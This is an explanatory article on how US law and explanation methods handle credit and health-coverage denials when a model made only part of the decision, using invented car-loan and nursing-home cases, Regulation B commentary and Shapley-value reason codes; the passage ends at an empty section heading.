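# Explaining denials of credit and medical care when a model made only part of the decision

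## How a denial passes through models, rules and people

When a bank refuses a loan or a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment, the decision often takes several steps. A statistical model scores or sorts the request, a rule compares the result with a cut-off, and an employee looks at the file and signs. A *denial pipeline* is a sequence of model outputs, rules and human reviews that ends in a refusal. US law usually entitles the refused person to specific reasons, but it seldom settles how to explain one step among several.

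In consumer credit, an *adverse action* is a refusal of credit or an unfavourable change to its terms. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require the lender to give the applicant specific and accurate *principal reasons*, meaning the main factors behind the action. In health insurance, *prior authorization* is an approval that the insurer requires before the patient receives a treatment. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health-policy research organisation KFF, distinguishes it from concurrent review, which happens while the patient is receiving care, and retrospective review, which happens afterwards. All three can depend on *medical necessity*, the standard, set by the health plan or by law, that care must meet before the plan will cover it. A *medical director*, a physician whom the insurer employs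 or hires for the purpose, often applies that standard. Insurers' denial rates for 2025 ranged from 2% to 25% in a KFF analysis reported by Hughes (2026) in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*.

### Two invented denials

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for an $18,000 car loan. The bank runs her credit report through a model, which returns a score of 641 and two *reason codes*, short standard phrases that explain a low score. Hers are "length of credit history" and "card balances too high". The bank's rule is to approve anyone at 680 or above, refuse anyone below 600, and send everyone in between to an underwriter, an employee who judges individual loans. The underwriter sees that she started a new job seven weeks ago, cannot confirm her salary from the single payslip she enclosed, and declines the loan. The bank lists the two reason codes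 in its letter to her.

Both codes accurately explain the score. But the underwriter lends to many people with a 641 and would have lent to this applicant if she had sent a second payslip. The score mattered too, because at 680 nobody would have looked at her payslips. The refusal depended on both her middling score and her unconfirmed salary, but the bank told her only about the score.

Now take a man of 81 who breaks a hip and, after surgery, moves to a nursing home for rehabilitation at his insurer's expense. On his arrival the insurer runs a model that compares him with past patients and predicts a stay of 16 days. Scheduling software books a review for day 14. On that day a nurse working for the insurer collects the therapy notes, records that he can walk 40 metres with a frame, and suggests ending coverage. A medical director reads the nurse's summary and signs a finding that daily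 skilled care is no longer medically necessary. Coverage stops on day 17. The insurer's letter to him contains the medical finding and no mention of a model. (The litigation over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long such patients will need care, concerns a pipeline of roughly this shape.)

The model's output was a number of days. It did not assess whether care was medically necessary, but it set the date on which somebody raised that question. Whether it did more than that depends on what the medical director did on day 14. The director may have weighed the notes and found that the man had recovered enough, or may have signed because the predicted date had arrived. The paperwork could look the same in both cases. The second would be a *rubber-stamp review*, a human sign-off without an independent assessment of the case.

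### The roles a model can play

A model *decides* when its output alone triggers the result and no person looks at the case. When a model only *scores*, someone else must decide what follows from the number. The applicant's 641 had no effect until the bank chose its cut-offs. A model can also *select* which cases go to a human reviewer, *set the time* of the review, as in the nursing home, or *recommend* an outcome to the person who signs. A language model can *draft the reasons* after the event. It may have had no part in the refusal, in which case its text is a reconstruction from the file. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* lists several of these uses among insurers, from routing requests and filling in forms to making recommendations about medical necessity. One tool can fill more than one role. The bank's model scored the applicant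 and, through the cut-offs, also selected her for human review.

A model can affect who is denied by selecting which requests go to human review, but this is easy to overlook because the selection seems only to speed up approvals. State insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* includes one insurer's description of a model intended only to approve requests or pass them to ordinary human review, never to deny them. Every denial therefore comes from the requests passed to review, and those patients face a risk of denial that patients approved by the model do not.

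A request can land in that pile because of how similar requests were decided in the past. Another insurer described a vendor's tool that uses patterns in past authorizations reviewed by clinicians to estimate the probability that a request meets medical necessity, and approves the request if the probability clears a threshold. A request that resembles previously refused requests will tend to fall below the threshold. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that AI tools can reinforce "historically unjust denial patterns".

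When a model recommends a decision, there is a different risk that the reviewer will go along with it. At least one insurer in the NAIC survey mentioned tools that monitor how long decisions take, to catch reviewers who rely too heavily on the AI's output.

### How widely US health insurers use such tools

The NAIC survey is the most recent one by state regulators. Sixteen states sent it on 31 October 2024 and asked for answers by 22 January 2025. It went to insurers that did business in one of those states and had more than $250 million in nationwide premiums in 2023, and to others with a significant share of a market there, so small insurers are largely missing. Ninety-three companies responded. The regulators asked whether each company used, planned to use or was exploring AI or machine learning in ten areas of business, from pricing and claims to fraud detection and marketing, and how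 far any deployment had got. They also asked about testing, governance and the role of humans.

Of the 93 companies, 78 (84%) said they used AI or machine learning somewhere in their health insurance operations. The definition was broad in one direction and narrow in another. It took in generalized linear models, a family of standard statistical techniques that includes ordinary regression, and it left out scorecards that map a person's characteristics to a decision by fixed rules. The figures closest to denials come from the 76 companies that sell individual major medical plans:

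| Task | Use, plan to use or explore | Already in production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding whether a treatment needs prior authorization | 26 (34%) | 7 |
| Reviewing prior authorizations for approval | 52 (68%) | 29 |
| Reviewing prior authorizations for denial | 9 (12%) | 4 |
| Utilization management (controlling the use of care) | 54 (71%) | 40 |
| Hiring utilization-management vendors that use AI | 34 (45%) | 28 |

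Employer plans show the same gap between approval and denial. In the regulators' summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, Humphreys (2025) counted 47 companies for approval and 7 for denial in small-employer plans, and 45 for approval and 5 for denial in large-employer plans.

The middle column of the table is easy to misread. NAIC's executive summary reports that 12% of companies use AI to deny prior authorizations, but that figure includes companies that were only planning or exploring it, and only four of the 76 had such a system running. The counts are also rough. Another table in the same report lists only 18 companies with AI in production anywhere in prior authorization, fewer than the 29 in the table above.

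Critics and insurers disagree about how often AI makes coverage decisions without a human. Monahan's review (2026), *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, credits an article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva with establishing that a proprietary AI, rather than a human reviewer, often generates coverage denials. KFF likewise writes that AI systems can help insurers make coverage decisions, often without any human involvement. Yet when the regulators asked companies what share of their algorithms ran with no human intervention, 54 of 84 said zero. At 57 of the 84, at least some algorithms suggested an answer to a human, who then decided. (The question covered every area of business and excluded generalized linear models.) The companies were reporting on themselves, but they had less reason to shade their answers because the states had promised not to use them to judge compliance. Critics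 and insurers may also be describing some of the same denials differently. If a model recommends refusal and a doctor signs without reading the file, an insurer can report this as a human decision even though a critic would attribute it to the machine.

The NAIC has since moved from surveys towards examinations. According to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group*, by August 2026 it was piloting a structured set of questions for regulators to ask insurers about how they use and oversee AI, and it could adopt them that autumn.

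### What the reasons are for

Someone who knows why she was refused can check whether the decision was based on a mistake, dispute it or appeal, and learn what to change before applying again. Reasons can also reveal unlawful grounds, such as sex, national origin or a proxy for either, though this usually takes a regulator or lawyer with many letters to compare. The duty to give specific reasons affects how underwriters decide, too, because they must have a reason to write down.

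A reason can do one of these jobs and fail at another. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for US public housing. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, either fact bars admission. A language model asked to explain the refusal wrote that the assets exceeded the limit. This explanation is true and cites the right regulation. The family can check the figure against its bank statements, and a lawyer can confirm that the rule exists. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home.

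A refusal can have several *sufficient* sets of facts, meaning the smallest sets that guarantee refusal whatever else is true. According to Arunkumar, an explanation gives the person a way to reverse the refusal only if it cites at least one fact from every such set, not counting facts that define what she is asking for. The family has two sets, {assets} and {home}, so citing only the assets doesn't give them a way out. Arunkumar encoded seven real rule systems, covering software permissions as well as food assistance, housing and student aid. In six of them, at least 95% of refusals with two or more such sets had no single correct reason that offered a way out. That percentage weights every possible combination of facts equally, so it describes the rules and doesn't estimate how many real applicants are stuck.

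The car loan has the opposite structure. The score and the unconfirmed salary were sufficient for a denial only together, so changing either would have prevented it. The bank's letter does point to one remedy, which is to spend months paying down cards and waiting for a longer credit history, but it omits the faster one, sending another payslip.

### Four things called an explanation

Much confusion about these cases comes from the word *explanation*, which covers at least four different things.

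| Sense | Car loan | Nursing-home stay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The legal ground for the refusal | Income not verified, as the bank's lending policy requires | Daily skilled care no longer medically necessary |
| The factors that moved the model | Short credit history, high card balances | Age, type of injury and other inputs to the 16-day forecast |
| The change that would have reversed the outcome | A second payslip, or 39 more points | Notes showing a continuing need for daily therapy; possibly a later review |
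| Who did what | Model scored, rule referred, underwriter declined | Model forecast, software scheduled, nurse suggested, medical director signed |

Most technical work concerns the factors that influenced the model's output. Feature attribution methods, for instance, divide that output among the model's inputs. Such explanations are usually judged by their faithfulness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. They argue that both the text of the US credit rules and the purposes of the underlying legislation require faithful explanations.

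A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. According to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the ideal one describes the smallest change that would have led the model to return a different result. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) groups counterfactuals with the principal reasons of US credit law because both pick out a few features of the applicant, and it explains what must be true for either to be useful. The recommended change must correspond to something a person can do. The change must matter only to the decision at hand, but an applicant who changes jobs to raise her income also changes much else. The model must also stay the same until she applies again.

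The account of what the model, the rules and the people each did has the least support in US law and the most in Europe. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people significantly affected by certain high-risk systems have a right to learn what part the system played in reaching the decision and what the decision's main elements were (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, goes further, arguing that the focus should be on how a model fits into the procedure and that a list of the model's weights may be deceptive.

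The central difficulty with partly automated denials is that a true account of one step can misdescribe the whole decision. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as a relation between an explanation and a model. The bank's letter could therefore pass any test of faithfulness and still mislead the applicant about why she didn't get the loan. If the nursing-home letter is misleading, it is misleading in the opposite way, because it reports the human finding and omits the forecast that brought it about.

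Explaining the pipeline as a whole might fix this where every step can be computed. Arunkumar can do so for public housing because the rules, and the way they combine, fit into a function that a computer can evaluate for every possible applicant. There is no such function for an underwriter's judgment. The bank can rerun its model with a lower card balance, but if it adds a second payslip to the file and gives it to another underwriter, it cannot be sure of getting the answer the first one would have given.

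## Credit denials that combine a score with human judgment

US credit law requires the bank to report the factors it considered, but not to work out what another underwriter would have done with a second payslip. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, issued under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), governs the notice to the applicant. The bank must tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must also either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

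The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers the regulation, gives much of the detail in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It need not list every factor either, and the CFPB doubts that more than four reasons are helpful. But the lender may not omit a principal reason just because its connection with repayment seems odd. If the age of the car the applicant wanted to buy was a principal reason for the denial, the letter must include it.

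### The score and the refusal need separate explanations

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires anyone who takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file, to disclose any credit score they used and the key factors that lowered it. This applies to landlords, employers and insurers as well as lenders. The usual limit is four factors, or five if one is the number of enquiries about the person. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the statute defines key factors as whatever adversely affected that individual's score, listed in order of effect.

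The FCRA factors therefore explain only the credit score, whereas the ECOA requires reasons for the lender's decision. Under comment 9(b)(2)-9 of the commentary, a lender cannot satisfy the ECOA by disclosing the FCRA factors. In the car loan, the bank would have to disclose the short credit history and high card balances alongside the score of 641. If it gives only those two factors as its principal reasons, it leaves out part of why it refused the loan.

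A borrower's FCRA rights also depend on how the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) makes this point about rental history. The car-loan applicant supplied her own payslip. If the bank had instead taken her salary from an outside database and refused her because of it, the bank would have had to disclose that it relied on an outside source.

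### Why "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not a reason

Regulation B specifically bars a lender from explaining a denial only by saying that it was based on the lender's internal standards or policies, or that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". Either statement could be true, but it tells the applicant almost nothing beyond the fact that the lender refused her.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) traces the notice requirement to amendments that Congress made in 1976. A federal appeals court summed up their goals in 1983 as "consumer protection and education". A notice that cites only the score does little to protect or educate the applicant. Suppose the credit bureau had wrongly recorded a $6,000 balance on a card that the car-loan applicant had paid off. The phrase "card balances too high" would show her which part of her credit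 report to check, unlike "score too low".

### Matching the reasons to the stage that refused her

Comment 9(b)(2)-7 covers lenders that use both a score and human judgment. Its general rule is that the reasons for denial "must come from the component of the system that the applicant failed". It then addresses three situations: the applicant fails the score, passes it but fails the human assessment, or falls in what the CFPB calls a gray band, where the score leads to neither approval nor denial.

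The car-loan applicant's 641 fell in her bank's gray band. She would have landed elsewhere with a different score. (The bank approves anyone at 680 or above, so the middle row of the table needs one change to the story: an underwriter also checks the file of everyone who passes.)

| Her score | What happens | Where the reasons must come from | What the letter would list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
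| 575 | The bank refuses her on the score, and nobody opens the file | The scored factors | Length of credit history; card balances |
| 700 | She passes the score, and the underwriter declines because of the payslip | The factors the underwriter reviewed | Unverified income |
| 641 | The score settles nothing, and the underwriter declines | Both | Length of credit history; card balances; unverified income |

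If her score is 575, the bank may not mention the payslip, because nobody considered it. She could spend a year improving her score and only then learn that her salary is also a problem.

If her score was 700, the bank may not use the reason codes to explain the denial, even though scoring software can produce them for good scores as well as bad ones. If the underwriter also disliked her card balances, and they were a principal reason for the denial, the bank would have to list them because the underwriter reviewed them, even though the model had already counted them and passed her.

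At a score of 641, the bank's actual letter breaks the rule because it listed only the two reason codes and omitted the unconfirmed salary. The reasons had to come from both the score and the underwriter's judgment. The commentary therefore already requires the letter to include the salary problem, which would have helped this applicant most. It is less clear whether the letter should also mention her new job, since that depends on whether the job was a principal reason for the denial or just something the underwriter noticed.

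The same rule applies if the human assessment comes before the score. The CFPB advises listing no more than about four reasons for the two components combined, but the comment has no formula for dividing them. A bank could list three scored factors and one human reason, or the reverse. A bank that automatically denies credit because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, must disclose that fact under comment 9(b)(2)-8.

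Instead of refusing her, the bank could have sent a notice of incompleteness asking for a second payslip. The commentary allows this when an application lacks information that the applicant could supply and the lender cannot decide without it. The bank could also have denied the loan and given incompleteness as the reason, but only if the file contained too little information for a decision. It is arguable whether hers did, since the underwriter reached a decision on it.

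Comment 9(b)(2)-7 works well when applicants simply pass or fail each stage. It works less well when the score determines how closely the bank reviews an application. Suppose a bank verifies the salaries of applicants who score between 680 and 720 and waives the check for higher scores. If an underwriter denies an applicant with a 700 because her income is unverified, the bank would give only that reason, since she passed the scoring stage. But with a 730, she would have received the loan without an income check.

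### When the underwriter only follows the score

Suppose the underwriter has forty files to clear in a morning, sees the 641 and declines the application without opening the payslip. The comment's rule for the gray band assumes that the lender "performs a judgmental assessment", but the underwriter made no such assessment, and none of the commentary's categories quite fits this case.

If the bank draws its reasons from both components, it will have to list something nobody considered, such as unverified income, which breaches the accuracy requirement. If it treats the refusal as purely human, comment 9(b)(2)-6 limits it to factors in the applicant's record that the decision-maker "actually reviewed". This underwriter reviewed only the score, and a low score is not an acceptable reason. Only the factors behind the score entered into the refusal, so the best reading of the rule is probably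 that the bank should list those, even though its policy does not treat 641 as a failing score.

But this would be the same letter the bank sent in the original story, with two reason codes and nothing about her salary. The letter breaks the rule if the underwriter assessed the file and probably complies if the underwriter ignored the file, and nobody can tell from the letter which happened.

A bank that tries to comply with the comment may make its explanations less accurate. If its software requires the underwriter to enter a human reason for every refusal in the gray band, an underwriter who didn't read the file will pick a plausible one. The letter will then cite both components and look more complete than an accurate letter citing only the score. If the invented reason is insufficient proof of income, the applicant might send in another payslip and be refused again, because proof of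 income played no part in the decision.

There is also a wide range of cases between merely signing off on a score and assessing the application. An underwriter may open the file, feel unsure and defer to the score. Regulation B has no test for how much an underwriter must read before the review counts as an assessment.

The applicant would find it hard to raise the question herself, because the lender need not label its reasons by component or disclose that a person took part. The commentary does require a notice that gives several lenders' reasons to indicate clearly which reasons belong to which lender. Colorado will require more than Regulation B does about the model's part. According to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, from 1 January 2027 banks there must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI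 used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct errors.

### Complex models and the sample form

The CFPB applied these rules to newer technology in two circulars, which are policy statements addressed to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, it concluded that a lender still owes specific reasons when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence, and it may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. The circular covers algorithms that lenders use "in any aspect of their credit decisions", so it includes a model that only sorts applicants for human review.

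Elizabeth Sullivan of CUNA, the credit unions' trade association, responded that few credit unions relied exclusively on such algorithms and that the circular contained no new interpretation of Regulation B, according to CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022). She was largely right about the interpretation, since most of the circular's analysis quotes or applies existing text. But Regulation B's requirements never depended on whether a lender relied exclusively on an algorithm.

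Circular 2023-03, of September 2023, was more demanding. Appendix C of Regulation B contains sample notices with a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. The CFPB warned lenders that ticking the nearest box is not enough if it does not describe the real reason. If a lender using a model denies someone credit because of her profession, giving the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably be unlawful. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague without details such as the type of shop or the goods. In a 2008 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission had already alleged that the card company CompuCredit reduced the limits of customers who used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

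Lenders might fairly object that the CFPB was asking for more detail than its own sample forms contain. Appendix C, in the copy on the website CustomsMobile, provides that "proper use" of the main sample forms satisfies the duty to give reasons. The phrase about insufficient income comes from the form's checklist.

The objection is weak in the profession example. The model scored the applicant's profession, and the lender inferred from it that her income was low. The lender therefore ticked the box for the wrong factor, which is not a proper use of the form. Another comment in the same appendix had long stated that checking the closest factor is not enough.

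The objection is stronger against the shopping example, because "purchasing history" is accurate, though general. The commentary accepts reasons as short as "length of residence" and does not require lenders to explain how a factor counted. The CFPB's best support was an example in the appendix, which says that a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" instead of the form's "insufficient credit references". That changes one word, which is much less than listing shops and goods. How specific a lender can be depends largely on what the model scored. If one input was the number of purchases at pawn shops, the lender can give "purchases at pawn shops" as the name of the factor. If the input was a single index built from thousands of transactions, the lender has no such name to give.

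### What the CFPB withdrew and what it left in place

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). It gave general reasons for the whole list and did not identify an error in either circular. It wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it saw no reliance on the documents strong enough to justify keeping them. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but added that it should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

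The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars were never binding, as the 2023 one stated. The ban on citing a failed score is in Regulation B itself, the rules on accuracy and combined systems are in the official commentary, and the warning about the closest box is in Appendix C. The withdrawal did remove the CFPB's explicit statement that an opaque model is no excuse, along with the examples about professions and shopping. A court could reach the same conclusions from the regulation, but it would have to do the reasoning itself.

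The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removes the *effects test*, under which a neutral lending practice could count as discrimination because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Under the revised commentary, a neutral criterion violates the ECOA only if it functions as a proxy designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not change section 1002.9, which covers adverse action notices, or the commentary on that section. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that strongly opposes the rule, also lists adverse action notices among the parts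 that remain unchanged.

Still, the rule makes a good notice less useful to some applicants. Someone who learns that a lender marked her down for a neutral-looking factor can no longer use Regulation B to argue that the factor's effect alone is discriminatory. She may still have a claim under state law or, for a mortgage, under the Fair Housing Act. Regulators will also get less information about denials. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule of May 2026 dropped the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans.

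The revised commentary also repeats a definition that fits modern models badly. A scoring system must meet certain statistical standards to use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, and a system that does not meet them is a "judgmental system". On a literal reading, this includes a poorly validated machine-learning model, so the reasons given for its denials must relate to the factors reviewed by "the person making the decision", even though there may be no such person.

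Opponents are challenging the 2026 rule in two courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in the District of Columbia to have it set aside. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC, which published Rouzer's announcement, represents the plaintiffs in that suit together with the Legal Defense Fund. Because the rule did not change section 1002.9, the duty to give reasons should remain whichever side wins.

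In November 2026, the advocacy group Better Markets criticized AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks. The group said the guidance ignored the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

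### Earnest and the missing reasons

States can enforce these duties too. On 10 July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement itself, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains the allegations. Earnest denied them and admitted nothing, and no court has ruled on them.

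Earnest's process was much like the car lender's. Automatic rules and models screened applicants, and a model then produced a score and recommended whether to approve the loan and at what price. Company policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. The state alleged that, in practice, ordinary underwriters could override the model until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to weigh them, and Earnest had no established way of recording exceptions. An underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm even when the model's score corresponded to a higher rate. Some applicants with similar finances got different results.

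The state also alleged that Earnest's notices were inaccurate. An employee who declined an applicant chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu that Earnest had built. Some versions of the menu lacked educational factors that the models used, such as school rank, type of degree and the cohort default rate, which is the average default rate on loans to students at a given school. When the right reason was missing, the employee picked another, which is the same "closest box" problem.

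Earnest later introduced a model to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes it failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had declined the application, "without insight as to why the model declined". The employee was explaining a decision they had not made. A signature on the file would show that a person had handled the refusal, but not that the person knew the reason for it.

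The state based its claim about notices on the ECOA and section 1002.9, which it enforced through its own consumer protection law. That claim did not depend on the circulars, and the 2026 rule does not change its legal basis. The state's separate claim about the cohort default rate is more open to challenge, because it alleged that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and Regulation B now rejects this kind of argument from effects.

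The settlement requires Earnest to have methods for ensuring that it uses interpretable models, a term the settlement does not define, and for checking the accuracy of each reason on every notice. For each application, Earnest must also keep the inputs, the model's prediction, the outcome and an account of how it used the prediction in underwriting. It must document every judgmental decision and keep that documentation for at least four years. Such records would help a lender apply comment 9(b)(2)-7 to a score of 641, because they could show whether the underwriter assessed the file or the score alone determined the decision.

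Even so, they might miss some of the human work. The settlement's definition of judgmental underwriting excludes reviews in which staff only verify income or validate documents and do not evaluate creditworthiness. The car lender's underwriter, who had discretion over the whole file, would probably fall within the definition, but a clerk who stopped the same loan because the payslip did not confirm the applicant's salary might not.

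## Choosing the reasons for a machine-learning credit denial

When a score alone decides a loan, the lender still has to choose which of the scored factors to name in the denial letter. Scoring software usually ranks the factors by how much each one hurt the applicant and prints the reason codes for the worst few. But there is more than one way to measure this, and the choice of method can change which reasons the letter gives.

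### Three rankings from one scorecard

Suppose a man applies for a credit card. The lender's scorecard adds up points for his payment history, his card utilization (the share of his card limits that he is using) and the age of his credit file. The lender approves anyone with at least 280 points, but he has 220, so it refuses him.

| Factor | His points | Maximum | Average among people who just pass | Lost from the maximum | Short of the just-passing average | His total if he earned the maximum |
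| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 120 | 160 | 140 | 40 | 20 | 260 |
| Card utilization | 60 | 140 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 300 |
| Age of file | 40 | 90 | 75 | 50 | 35 | 270 |

If the lender ranks the factors by points lost from the maximum, a letter with two reasons will name utilization and age of file. If it ranks them by how far he falls short of people who just pass, the letter will name age of file and payment history. Utilization drops out because people who just pass tend to use their cards heavily too.

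The just-passing comparison produces a letter that omits utilization, the only factor that could reverse the denial on its own. The applicant needs 60 more points. Paying down his cards could add up to 80, while a perfect payment history would add only 40 and the oldest possible file only 50.

Comment 9(b)(2)-5 in the CFPB's commentary on Regulation B does not require a single method for ranking the factors behind a denial, but it gives two examples. A lender may identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results to either.

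The two examples can contradict each other. Suppose all applicants average 135 points for payment history, 95 for utilization and 65 for age of file. The man is then furthest below average on utilization (35 points), followed by age of file (25) and payment history (15). The lender could put utilization first or last and still follow one of the CFPB's examples. With three factors, the lender could name all of them, but it couldn't do that for a model with hundreds of inputs.

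### Shapley values

The scorecard is an easy case because its points add up. Once the lender has picked a comparison, it can subtract to find each factor's share of the shortfall. Machine-learning models often contain *interactions*, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, high utilization might be a mild warning in a twenty-year-old credit file and a serious one in a file that is eight months old. When factors interact, subtraction no longer gives each one a separate share of the shortfall.

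The usual remedy is the *Shapley value*, a feature's average contribution to an output over all orders in which features can be added. It comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how players in a cooperative game should divide their winnings. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted it to credit denials at the bank Wells Fargo. Their method starts from the profile of an approved applicant, switches the features one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and records how far the model's output moves at each switch. It then averages each feature's movements over every possible order. For feature $k$ in a set $N$ of $n$ features, the result is

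$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the approved applicant's. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $k$.

With two features there are only two orders. Suppose a model produces a risk score, where higher is worse, and the lender refuses anyone above 15. An approved applicant with low utilization and an old file scores 10. High utilization alone would raise that to 16, a young file alone to 12, and both together to 30. The refused applicant has both, so there is a gap of 20 to divide between the two features.

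- Utilization adds 6 if it switches first (10 to 16) and 18 if it switches second (12 to 30), an average of 12.
- File age adds 2 if it switches first (10 to 12) and 14 if it switches second (16 to 30), an average of 8.

The shares are Shapley values, which always add up to the total, here 20 points. Separately, the two features would have added only 8 points. The other 12 come from their combination, and the method splits them equally between the two.

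That even split can keep important factors out of the letter. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization together raise the log-odds of default (a common scale for credit risk) by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent enquiries add 2.5 by themselves. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and utilization, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting either credit history or utilization would remove the whole 4. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's utilization, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

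Ranking each factor by how much the score would improve if that factor alone changed fails when the model applies one penalty if either of two factors is bad and the applicant is bad on both. Changing one factor leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives no weight to either factor. The family barred from public housing by both its assets and its home was in this position. Shanklin and colleagues use the example to demand a justification for Shapley rankings, but they do not propose a replacement.

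### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

Shapley values depend on the *baseline*, the approved profile from which the calculation starts. In the three-factor scorecard, the points lost from the maximum and the shortfalls from the just-passing average are both Shapley values, with different baselines.

According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly set the baseline at or near the most favourable value of every feature. Their demonstration used the 75th percentile of each. An applicant with those values had a 1.6% chance of default, although the lender would have approved anyone up to 25%. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline much closer to the cut-off. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving her, so it should compare her with the standard she missed. The commentary's just-passing example also supports this comparison.

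Even among applicants who barely pass, there are different comparison groups to choose from. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested how much this choice matters. (Agus Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo paper.) They simulated credit-bureau records and trained a *gradient-boosted* model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They set the cut-off to refuse the riskiest 20% and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs, comparing each refused applicant with 50 people who had barely passed. They chose those 50 either at random or by picking the people whom the model's trees sorted most similarly to the applicant.

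Switching from the random group to the similar group changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov knew the true formula for default risk. Replacing the trained model with that formula changed the leading reason for about 7%. The choice of comparison group therefore affected the leading reason far more than the model's errors did.

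They describe one applicant in detail, chosen because switching comparison groups had an unusually large effect. This person was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000 and had one account at least 90 days overdue. The randomly chosen people also used 53% of their limits on average, but only 54% of them had a recorded late payment. In that comparison, late payments accounted for more than the whole gap and card use for none of it. Everyone in the similar group had a late payment, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so card use became the leading reason. The random group is closer to the commentary's just-passing example, which averages over everyone near the passing score, but letters based on either group would accurately describe the same model.

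The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet when they were compared with the random group, the age of their file was the second-largest factor counting against them. Sudjianto and Burakov built this oddity into the simulation on purpose, by making young files less risky when card use is high. A lender that followed the ranking would write "length of credit history", and the applicant would conclude that 24 years was too short. Nair and colleagues would prevent this by building the model so that predicted risk moves only in the expected direction as a factor improves, which means an older file could never count against an applicant.

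### Correlated inputs and grouped reasons

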